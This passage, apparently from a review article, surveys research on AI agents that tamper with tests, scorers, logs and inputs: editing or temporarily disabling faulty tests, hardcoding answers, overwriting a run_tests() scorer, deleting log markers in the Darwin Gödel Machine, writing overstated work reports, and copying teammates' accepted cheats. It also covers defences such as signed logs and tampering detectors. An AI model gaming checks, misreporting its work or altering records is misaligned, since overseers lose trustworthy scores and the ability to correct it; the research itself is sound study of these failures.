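DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero allow a closer comparison because they share an architecture and the data from their first stage of training. V3 then learned mostly from example answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. The gap between them is 13.3 percentage points (interval 8.9 to 17.4). As Thaman points out, all of their later training differs, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap.

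All 13 models also had higher exploit rates on the hard variants, where a successful honest run took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. In chains, the exploit rate rose sharply at a length of five. Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check for itself. This is plausible, but each model ran only five chains of each length.

Thaman then hardened the environment against exploits with four measures. One moved the scoring files to places the agent couldn't write to and tightened the format checks. The others removed files with useful hints from the workspace, randomised intermediate results, and checked that each step had taken place. The first measure had the largest effect of any single one, cutting the exploit rate from 6.5% to 3.8%. All four together cut it to 0.8%, a fall of 5.7 points (interval 4.8 to 6.6), or 87.7% of the original rate.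 Task success hardly changed, at 82.8% against 83.2%.

The 6.5% starting point is puzzling, since the standard rates in the table average only 4.6%. It may include some hard variants. The 87.7% reduction combines all six categories, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 0.8% was tampering.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

Zhong and colleagues took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. For example, if a function should return 2 for some input, the test requires 3. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both values. They instructed the agent to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is faulty. A program that follows the task must therefore fail, so any pass proves that the agent broke the instructions.

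This holds only if the changed tests contradict the task. A language model wrote the changes, so Zhong and colleagues checked them for SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects. They ran each changed test on the known correct solution and on the unrepaired code, and discarded the test if either passed. This left 349 tasks in each version. They could not run this check for LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, because they had no standard solutions for it. They used 103 of its tasks in each version.

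On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. Each of these rates could be off by about five points in either direction by chance. On the short LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 passed only three of 103, or 2.9%.

Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of their passes on conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of their passes: changing tests, redefining equality, hardcoding, and keeping a hidden record so that the same call gives different answers at different times. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the transcripts. Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, which suggests that it edited tests in roughly 40% of all the conflicting tasks.

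That is far more than the roughly 1% of observations in Thaman's benchmark, but the two studies measure different things. Thaman's agents could succeed honestly and had many other ways to cheat. Zhong and colleagues' agents could pass only by breaking a rule, and they could edit the file that contained the obstacle. Their figures show what agents do when an honest attempt can't pass. This is probably rare in ordinary work, but it does happen because real test suites contain mistakes.

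Some of these edits are also less sinister than the word "cheating" suggests. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 repaired a fault in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and confirmed with a separate script that the repair worked. The altered test still failed. The model recognised that the test made no sense, reversed its condition despite the instruction not to, and disclosed the change in its final summary. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the reported score R was 1, the test gave M = 0 before the model's edit, and the repair was correct, so V = 1. The integrity error of 1 and the validity error of −1 cancelled out, so the reported result was right, but someone who saw only the score couldn't tell this edit from one that hid a broken repair.

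Which methods of cheating still work depends on how access to the tests is restricted. When Zhong and colleagues restored the original test files before scoring, editing them no longer helped. This was effective against Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but it didn't stop agents from hardcoding or redefining equality. Hiding the tests completely brought the pass rate close to zero, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the normal versions of the tasks, where reading the tests legitimately helps. Most of the few remaining passes came from programs that accepted a wide range of possible tests, so a pass on a hidden test is weaker evidence of cheating.

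Pass rates also depended on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest, while o3 still passed 33% with the strictest. Letting agents end a task by asking for a person to step in lowered GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but lowered Opus 4.1's much less.

### A scorer that an answer can replace

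In another experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to test whether a model would learn to replace its scorer without being prompted to cheat. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems and rewarded it when its solution passed. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. The environment had a deliberate flaw that let the model replace this function by defining its own run_tests() in its answer.

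Before training, the model exploited the flaw or tried to in only 0.09% of its answers. In every observed run, it learned to exploit the flaw within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers to the evaluation problems passed the model's own run_tests() but failed the real tests. Some of the replacement functions returned without checking anything, and others printed the outputs instead of comparing them. Models trained without the flaw did this in about 0% of cases. The researchers varied the function's name during the evaluation, so the model hadn't just memorised the name "run_tests".

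Another 14% of the answers solved the problem correctly and replaced the function anyway. This was also tampering, but the reported score matched the real tests, so the integrity error was zero. Counting how often agents tamper can therefore give quite different results from measuring how much tampering changes the scores.

The model may not have understood what run_tests() was for. When the researchers used a prompt explaining that the function checks test cases and raises an error if one fails, the rate was about 21%, down from 79%. They ran this variant only once, and results varied a lot between runs, so it's unclear how much confusion contributed. When they ran the real tests on every answer during training and subtracted reward for each exploit, the rate stayed near zero.

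Qwen wrote each answer in a single step without tools, so it wasn't an agent by the definitions used here. It could still replace its scorer because the scorer ran its answer as a program. An image classifier also gives one output per input, but its scorer only compares that output with a label. A static classifier therefore can't alter its measurement, both because it has no tools and because its scorer doesn't run its output.

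### Models of late 2026

More recent models seem to edit tests less on short problems, though the evidence is thin. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran three Anthropic models on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks and let them change the test file. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All 46 passes came from hardcoding or from changing the program to fit the faulty test, and none left an edited test behind.

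With no lasting edits in 46 passes, the true share could still be around 6%. The tasks also made hardcoding easy, because one extra line satisfies one wrong expected value. No model passed a conflicting task, where a single special case doesn't help. These results don't show what the same models would do in a large software project, where Zhong and colleagues found most of the test editing.

In at least three runs, Sonnet 5.5 edited the test file to disable the faulty check, ran the tests and restored the file in its next call. The final score didn't depend on these edits, and the final files showed no trace of them. Ghosh found them in a log the agent couldn't alter, which recorded every tool call.

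Blocking all changes to the files doesn't stop agents from looking for answers. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine recent models 20 difficult repair tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task. The environment was read-only and had no network access, so the agents could only read the code and propose a repair. Gui had also removed the later versions of the projects, which contain the real repairs. Nearly all the models still searched for the repairs, first in the project's version history, then in its raw storage, and finally across the whole disk. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action was looking at the installed packages, which Gui considers normal for that task.

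The integrity error in this experiment was zero because nothing was writable, and the agents' searches found no answers. Gui therefore counted attempts, and his counts depend on what he treats as suspicious. For example, his most severe category includes listing the system's source folders, which an engineer might do for honest reasons. Some of the agents' written reasoning is less ambiguous. During one repair to the Linux kernel, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash noted that the task looked like a benchmark and that the real repair might still be in the repository, then searched for it.

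## Altering logs and other records

An agent's score usually depends on the files that remain at the end of an episode. A log lists each command the agent ran and what the command returned, which gives testers a second measurement to check the first. Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited tests and then undid the edits, and such a log was Ghosh's only evidence of them. If Sonnet could have changed the log too, Ghosh would have had nothing to check the files against.

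Unlike a static classifier, which has no part in producing its record, an agent writes much of its own: the final report, the commit messages, and often a progress file that another agent will read later. The test output also comes partly from programs the agent wrote. Ghosh points out that in many real deployments even the session transcript is on the machine where the agent works, and the agent can write to it.

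### False, missing and changed entries

If an agent edits the CIFAR-10 evaluation script so that it prints 99, the record of that edit can be flawed in several ways, and each flaw keeps a different inspection from detecting the edit.

| Fault in the record | Example | Inspection it defeats | Inspection that can still find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | The agent reports that it left the script alone | Reading the report | Comparing the report with the log |
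| Missing entry | The log has no entry for the edit | Searching the log for forbidden actions | Comparing the number of entries with a count kept elsewhere |
| Changed entry | The log shows a harmless command instead of the edit | Searching the log and counting its entries | Comparing the log with a copy the agent couldn't write to |

If the testers take the score directly from an intact scorer, the score stays correct even when the agent falsifies a record. But if they copy the score from the agent's report, an agent that writes 99 there causes the same integrity error as one that makes the scoring script print 99.

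### False statements in reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found that 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. The margin of sampling error is about 4.5 percentage points either way.

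In a separate set of 339 claims, most of which an agent had withdrawn after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone. One agent had to repair a database with missing tables. It added code to create them and reported that they would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to carry out. The user found out by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

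This looks more like carelessness than tampering. Yang and colleagues also count a claim as unfaithful if it goes beyond the evidence, even if it later turns out to be true, so the 37% is not a rate of lying. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites another count, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found in 20,574 coding sessions. This figure can't be compared with the 37% because it is a percentage of the episodes, not of the sessions.

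A careless report can earn a high score if the grader doesn't check it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro claimed to have run an extra check on its results by cataloguing 30 items in one text and 14 in another. The code it ran contained no such catalogue. A language model graded the report without comparing it with the code and gave it full marks on every dimension. The grader was intact, so this was a validity error. An image classifier can't make this kind of error because it returns only a label, with no account of how it worked.

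The figures for research agents are less certain than those for coding agents. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes that the research-agent figures come almost entirely from expert reviewers or a single language-model judge, and that researchers have validated these verdicts for whole papers at most, not for individual claims.

Comparing reports with logs catches false reports fairly well. Yang and colleagues built a detector that breaks a report into claims and looks for support for each one in the log. It reached a macro-F1 of 93% (a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms), about 13 points higher than the same model scored when given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. However, the people who labelled the reports also used the logs to decide what was true. If an agent had altered the log to match a false report, both the detector and the labellers would probably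 have accepted the report.

Sometimes an agent leaves something out because nobody asked. In Ghosh's experiments with impossible tasks, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardcoded an answer in 52 passes and never mentioned it while they worked. When Ghosh asked for a final report, they disclosed the hardcoding in all 52. The request invited disclosure by asking for anything the user should know, and an agent might say less in a report meant to impress someone.

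### The missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine

In an experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an agent removed entries from a log. The system starts with one coding agent, which rewrites its own code. It tests each new version and keeps the working ones in an archive, then picks versions from the archive to modify again, favouring those with high scores. Only the software around the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changes.

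When its input became very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one case, it reported six passing tests that had never been run. Zhang and colleagues gave the system the goal of eliminating these false reports.

To count false reports of tool use, the software inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in Claude's ordinary text, Claude was imitating a tool call. Each version of the agent could earn up to one point per task for having no false reports. If it had none, it could earn up to one more for using real tools in every call to Claude. The final score was the average over three tasks.

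After 150 rounds, the second-best version scored 1.67. It had legitimately reduced the problem, and its predecessors had tried methods such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. The best version scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had removed the code that logged the markers, although the instructions said not to change the markers. The check then found no false reports, but Claude could still produce them, so selecting by score alone would have picked a version that had disabled the check.

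The agent did this even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the functions that checked for markers. They found that such exploits were more frequent when the functions were visible, so hiding them helped but didn't prevent this case. The functions were intact, but they relied on a log that the agent could edit, and they counted the absence of markers as a good result.

It is unclear whether the model meant to defeat the check, though the effect on the score is the same either way. The new code still recorded tool calls, but in a different format, and a comment describes the change as a move to structured logging. A programmer might make the same change to tidy up the code.

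Zhang and colleagues could identify the exact lines because the archive preserved the history of changes, and the agents' task didn't include changing the archive. This is a single case from one run with three test tasks, so it shows that an agent can remove the evidence on which its score depends, but not how often agents do so. (It may not be unusual for this system, since changes to record-keeping made up 30% of the findings when Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, had a language model audit its main runs.)

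### Changed transcripts

Ghosh tested whether Sonnet 5.5 would alter its own transcript. In 40 runs on impossible coding tasks, the transcript was in a folder that Sonnet could write to, and in half of the runs the prompt named the file and mentioned that a reviewer would read it. Sonnet never changed the transcript, though with only 40 runs the true rate could still be as high as 8.8%. No command touched the folder, so Ghosh concludes that Sonnet didn't look for the opportunity, rather than finding it and declining.

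In five of the 40 runs, Sonnet wrote a report stating that the tests passed before it had run them. The tests then failed, and Sonnet corrected the report each time. The false versions were visible in the log, but a tester who read only the final files would have missed them.

Ghosh tested the effect of altering a transcript by replacing the model with a script that took a forbidden action and then changed the transcript. A simple automatic reader missed the action in the altered transcript but found it in a copy the harness had kept elsewhere. Ghosh also kept a signed log, in which a key outside the agent's reach produces a code that matches the entries. When he deleted four entries from the log, the signature check failed. The harness's copy was just as good for spotting the forbidden action, but the signature also reveals later changes made by anyone who doesn't have the key.

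### Why several records may be no better than one

The value of keeping more records depends on whether they can fail separately. Suppose testers keep three records of an episode, and an agent that tries to falsify them succeeds with probability 0.1 on each. If the successes are independent, the agent falsifies all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If one permission gives access to all three, the probability is 0.1, the same as with a single record.

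Independent records also let testers detect when the agent has falsified some records but not all. The agent falsifies at least one of the three with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. In nearly all of these cases (0.270 of the 0.271), at least one true record remains, and the testers can see that it conflicts with a false one. If the records share a permission, they are either all true or all false, so comparing them cannot reveal falsification.

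Even a small chance of a shared permission matters more than an extra record. If 5% of workspaces have a permission that opens all three records, the probability that all three fail is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.006. Adding a fourth record that the same permission also opens lowers this only to about 0.005, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared permission.

These figures apply to an agent that tries to falsify every record. An agent with a reason to alter one record usually has the same reason to alter the others, so its attempts aren't independent even if each record has separate permissions. Separate permissions can make the success of each attempt independent, but not if the same weakness gives access to every record.

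Several records can also share a source, so a single edit can change them all. In the CIFAR-10 workspace, the script prints the accuracy, a results file stores it, and the agent repeats it in the report. If the agent makes the script's function return 99, all three show 99. A list of commands that the harness keeps outside the workspace would show the edit, because its contents don't come from the script.

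### Detecting tampering when every reading is positive

The hardest case for a tester is when every record indicates success. Roger and colleagues apparently ran the first systematic experiments on this problem. The programs with a diamond in a vault are one of their four datasets. Each example in the four datasets has a text, several yes/no measurements of one outcome, and the true outcome, which the detector never sees during training.

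| Dataset | Training examples | What the measurements check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 in each of eight versions | Shine, hardness and printed contents of the vault | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | 3,825 | The bank's website, a call to the bank, and the transactions | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
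| Text properties | 5,313 | Three traits of a rewritten text | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of training on the true outcomes |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | Whether a program passes each test | No method beat the baselines |

Part of each dataset is "trusted", meaning people understand those examples well enough to know the measurements are right. In the rest, an example's measurements may all be positive because the outcome is good (a real positive) or because something interfered with them (a fake positive). A detector has to tell these apart, and its score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

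Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text. To predict that a check for the diamond will pass, the model may have to determine whether the diamond is there or the program has rewritten the check. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to extract this information from the model's internal activations.

The probe that did best on the stories and text properties learns to separate trusted examples from examples whose measurements conflict. Such conflicts are evidence of tampering. If someone hacks one of two cameras, for example, the footage won't match. Roger and colleagues then apply the probe to examples where all the measurements are positive, hoping that successful tampering looks similar to failed tampering inside the model. This is harder if one permission gives access to every record, because tampering then produces few conflicts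 to learn from.

On the diamond programs, this probe scored 0.93. Another probe, trained to separate trusted positives from all other positives, scored 0.91. The paper says in one passage that no method comes close to a probe trained on the true outcomes, but says in a summary that four methods do.

The results on function correctness are less relevant to tampering than they seem. In one example, a program that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, and it passes because the tests only check 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. This is a validity error, not tampering. It also leaves no conflicting evidence of a failed attempt, which Roger and colleagues suggest may be why their methods did badly.

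Their main caveat is that no model produced the tampering in these examples. They built the false readings into the data, and nothing optimized the examples to avoid detection. They recommend testing the detectors against agents trained to evade them, and expect their simple methods to fail seriously in some important cases.

Later work on a related method supports this caution. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors to flag cases where a model's internal activity differs substantially from its activity during training. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to test them.

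## Changing the inputs that come later

An agent can get a false score without touching the scorer or the logs by changing the scorer's inputs. Suppose the agent's network in the CIFAR-10 workspace classifies 6,400 of the 10,000 test images correctly. If the agent deletes 3,000 of the 3,600 misclassified images, the original script counts 6,400 correct answers out of 7,000 and reports 91.4%. It would report 64% on the full test set, so the integrity error is about 27 points.

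The deletion also distorts every later comparison. Suppose a new version of the network would get 7,000 of the original images right, of which the old version got 5,600 right and 1,400 wrong. If the agent chose at random which of the old version's mistakes to delete, the new version would get about 5,833 of the remaining 7,000 images right, or 83.3%. The new version is better, but it scores lower than the old one on the remaining images, so the agent drops it.

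An agent's early action can affect everything that comes after it, whereas a static classifier's output on one image has no effect on the other images. On a test of 10,000 images, one output changes the score by at most 0.01 percentage points.

### Within an episode

In a task with several steps, later steps often use files from earlier ones. An agent can skip a slow step by inventing the file the next step needs, which was the most common kind of exploit Thaman saw in chained tasks. The later steps may then run correctly on invented data.

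In a game, the position after each move is the input to the next move. An agent that can write to the file holding a chess position could give itself a winning position and then win with legal moves. A scorer that only checks who won would not detect the change. Thaman cites a 2025 Palisade Research report that reasoning models in a chess set-up showed behaviour resembling specification gaming (meeting the literal goal but not its intent).

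*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, gives a more detailed example. The agents in the study install whatever a software project needs to run its tests. Matter gave one project a security check that depended on a secret key, but left the key out. An agent called SetupX searched for the key and tried to guess it. It then invented a key, wrote a replacement package that returned it, and changed the expected signature in the test to match.

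Changing the signature is tampering and causes an integrity error. The replacement package is harder to classify. The agent's job was to supply working packages, so a fake one is bad work that passes the test, which makes it a validity error. The agent's instructions didn't rule out either step.

Matter also built small projects that required a package the agent couldn't legitimately get. SetupX invented a replacement in all 16 runs without a rule against doing so, and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit rule in the prompt. In a simpler harness with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem, neither of the two models tested cheated in any of 16 runs. The samples are small, but they suggest that many of these inventions come from agents that have no accepted way to give up.

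### From one agent to the next

Agents often leave files for other agents, so one agent's output can become another's input. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each task was a short programming problem from *ImpossibleBench* with a faulty test that no correct program can pass, and the instructions forbade tampering with the tests and hardcoding.

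Agents in teams could open a shared file containing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The harness labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it got the faulty test to pass by forbidden means. Those means include hardcoding, so the rates below are not rates of tampering.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because some problems are easier to cheat on, and those would produce both more cheats for teammates to see and more cheating afterwards.

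Experiments in which Vaid planted the file's contents avoid this difficulty. Adding one accepted cheat raised Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time without the planted cheat and 86% with it, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose less, from 17% to 58%. Luna's starting rate of 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, apparently because the instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received this sentence and saw no one else's work, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams with an empty file and without the sentence, 4 of 68 did.

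Labelling a cheat as rejected helped only partly. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. An "accepted" label seems to work as permission, but the code also shows agents a method that passes. Warnings worked best before a cheat was accepted. After an honest teammate warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was marked as accepted.

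The effect faded once agents could no longer see the cheat. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32%, and with 168 agents in each group a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. When the honest agents Vaid had planted stayed silent, the share of cheating agents reached 30% on the first problem. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

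Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But not all Anthropic models resist copying. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Claude Opus 4.7 produced reward hacks in 52% to 85% of its submissions after seeing those of one source agent, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. The two papers differ in models, tasks and kinds of cheat, so neither supports a ranking of companies.

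*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* also looks at what happens after the agent that started the cheating has left. Each new agent receives k passing submissions from the agent before it. Let x be the share of these that are hacks, θ₁ the probability that an agent cheats when exactly one of its k examples is a hack, and u₀ the probability that it passes honestly when none are. A simple approximation shows when cheating spreads. If x is small, an agent sees a hack with probability of about kx and produces one with probability of about kxθ₁. It passes honestly with probability of about u₀. The share of hacks among the next passing submissions is then roughly

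x′ ≈ (kθ₁ / u₀) · x

Cheating grows if kθ₁ is larger than u₀ and dies out if it is smaller. With five examples and θ₁ = 0.05, the ratio kθ₁/u₀ is 0.31 on easy tasks, where agents pass honestly 80% of the time, and 1.25 on hard tasks, where they do so 20% of the time. The experiments fit this pattern. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks, but on hard tasks the hacks often persisted. In one chain using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the hacks became more common and their accompanying justifications became more persuasive.

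The shared file in Vaid's experiments was accurate, because the cheating code had passed the visible tests. An agent can therefore make later agents' work worse without falsifying anything.

### Code that self-improving agents keep

A self-improving agent passes on code as well as examples, because it rewrites its own harness and later versions inherit the changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), one version removed the log markers that a check relied on. In their audit of self-improving agents, Wang and colleagues looked for such edits in the published runs of five systems.

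They describe each suspicious edit by the role of the affected code and the obligation that the edit breaks. There are five roles:

- execution, which loads and runs a version of the agent;
- evaluation, which turns its results into scores;
- selection, which decides which versions to keep;
- recording, which stores versions, results and decisions;
- propagation, which supplies code, records or memory to later rounds.

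The table lists the seven obligations, with invented violations from the CIFAR-10 workspace.

| Obligation | What must hold | Invented violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion people draw from it | Testing on training images and calling the result test accuracy |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it represents | Saving 99% when the script computed 64% |
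| Procedural integrity | Computations and decisions follow the set procedure | Reporting the best of three runs instead of their average |
| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within permitted limits | Opening the file of test labels |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files keep their contents | Overwriting the test images |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each result belongs to the right version, run and source | Filing an old version's score under a new version |
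| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present | Leaving images that crashed the script out of the total |

In one of their examples, a two-line edit replaces the accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves it. The edit affects the recording role and breaks representational fidelity. If later versions inherit those lines, they all get a perfect score, and the system can no longer distinguish good changes from bad ones.

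The role and the obligation don't depend on what the model intended or whether the edit raised the score, so a careless edit that loses some results counts the same as one that hides failures. The categories in this audit also include leakage and some validity errors, so its "harness tampering" is broader than tampering as defined here.

### How well the auditor works

Real changes don't come with verified labels, so Wang and colleagues first built a test with known answers. They took recorded changes from three of the systems and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, insert pairs of edits. One edit in each pair breaks an obligation, while the other is a harmless edit in the same place that appears to serve the same purpose. The auditing models had to either judge a given piece of code or find the tampering in a whole change.

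Claude Opus 5 did best at judging pieces of code it was given, with 90.4% correct. Finding the tampering was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless counterparts. Wang and colleagues chose the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna for the real runs. It had found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless counterparts.

A false-positive rate of 6.3% sounds low, but it applies to each edit, and one round of self-improvement can contain many edits. If a change has n harmless edits and Luna flags each one independently with probability 0.063, the probability of at least one false finding is

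1 − 0.937ⁿ

For 20 edits, this is about 73%. The last column of the table gives the number of harmless edits per round at which false alarms alone would produce the reported rate.

| System | What it changes | Rounds with a finding | Findings per round | Harmless edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Designs for agents | 84.6% | 1.12 | 29 |
| HyperAgents | Agents and the process that improves them | 73.6% | 0.94 | 20 |
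| DGM | A coding agent's own code | 63.1% | 1.18 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | Files for research tasks, but not its own harness | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
| AFlow | Workflows made of model calls | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |

The numbers in the last column are plausible for real code changes, so the rates alone don't show that tampering is common. But false alarms may be rarer in real runs than in the test. Luna's rate of 6.3% comes from edits written to resemble tampering, and most edits in a real change probably look nothing like it. With a false-positive rate of 1% per edit, 20 harmless edits would produce at least one finding only 18% of the time.

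The error could also go the other way. Real changes contain ambiguous edits that no one designed to be clearly harmless or clearly wrong. The test counted a false alarm only when Luna flagged one of the planted harmless edits, so flags on the rest of the change didn't affect the 6.3% false-alarm rate. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, which would make the reported rates too low.

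The results don't fit the assumption that false alarms are independent, either. Independent false alarms common enough to flag 84.6% of ADAS's rounds would produce about 1.8 findings per round, but Luna reported 1.12. For the DGM, the same calculation gives just under 1, but Luna reported 1.18. Luna may tend to stop after naming one or two problems, or some changes may contain several related problems.

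Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but the rates in the table are the model's counts, so they are best read as the share of rounds that warrant further checking.

The breakdown by role is even less reliable. For example, half of the findings in HyperAgents concerned procedural integrity, and 59% affected evaluation code. But in the test, Luna both found the tampering and named the right role for only 40.2% of the planted edits, which is roughly half of the edits it found.

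### Edits that last for a whole run

Wang and colleagues also traced the ancestors of the best agent in each run to see how long the suspicious edits lasted. In HyperAgents and the DGM, some edits from the first ten rounds remained at the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 rounds. The final best agents had an average of 5.2 suspicious edits in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the DGM, compared with 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. AFlow's runs lasted at most 20 rounds, so its edits had less time to build up. ADAS's published files don't record which version came from which.

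Selection can make a rare edit common. Suppose a system tests 20 new versions whose true scores differ by at most three points, and one version contains an edit that adds ten points to its measured score. If the system chooses the version with the highest measured score, it will always choose the one with the edit. Only 5% of the candidates had the edit, but all the descendants of the chosen version will inherit it unless something removes it.

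An edit's persistence doesn't prove that this happened. Code usually stays in a program until someone has a reason to remove it, so an edit that never affected the score can last just as long. A harmless edit that Luna flagged by mistake would also count as a persistent finding. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to remove each edit from the final agent and measure the agent's score again.

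### Data for the next round of training

An agent's work can also influence the training of later models. Developers may train a model on episodes that scored well, or on feedback from users of earlier versions. If an episode enters the training data because of a false score, the next model can learn the behaviour that produced the false score. This change would be harder to undo than an edited file, because it is spread across the model's weights.

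There is little evidence on this. All the agents in Vaid's experiments had fixed weights, so seeing a cheat changed only their input text. Vaid calls it an open problem whether accepted cheats in a shared memory or a training set would cause lasting changes.

### Classifiers that change their own future data

Classifiers also change their future inputs once people use them, which is the strongest objection to a sharp distinction between classifiers and agents. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which customers will default on a loan. The bank charges those customers a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. The prediction helps cause defaults that appear in the bank's next set of training data.

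In ordinary machine learning, a model with parameters θ faces data from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the model's predictions. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

Here Z is a data point, ℓ is the loss (a measure of how wrong the prediction is) and E stands for the average. A model θ_PS is a stable point if no other model would do better on the data that θ_PS brings about:

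θ_PS = arg min_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(Z; θ)

If a bank's model is stable, retraining it on the latest data gives the same model again. A stable model may not have the lowest performative risk, because a different model might lead to data that are easier to predict.

Their coin example shows the difference. Each coin has a visible feature X, equal to 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the prediction changes the probability of heads. The best parameter for the current data is μ + εθ. Setting this equal to θ gives the stable point, μ/(1 − ε). Minimising the performative risk under squared-error loss gives μ/(1 − 2ε) instead.

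If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a model trained before anyone uses it has θ = 0.2. Retraining moves θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually to the stable point of 0.25. For coins with X = 1, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 75%, which is correct. The model with the lowest performative risk has θ = 0.333 and predicts 83%, although the true probability is only 77%. Its average loss is still slightly lower, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions make the coins less random.

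*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning from steering. The stable model in the coin example only learns, because it fits the data as they are. The model with the lowest risk also steers, because its loss is lower partly as a result of changing the data.

Repeated retraining doesn't always converge on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges quickly if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a minimum amount everywhere) and the data don't change too much in response to the model. In a simulated credit market where applicants adjusted their details to get a better score, retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change little, but failed to converge when they could change a lot. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the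 convergence result to a broad class of algorithms that update as data arrive. But a stable model can still perform badly, and in some cases described in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods for finding stable points end at the model with the highest performative risk.

### When training favours changing the users

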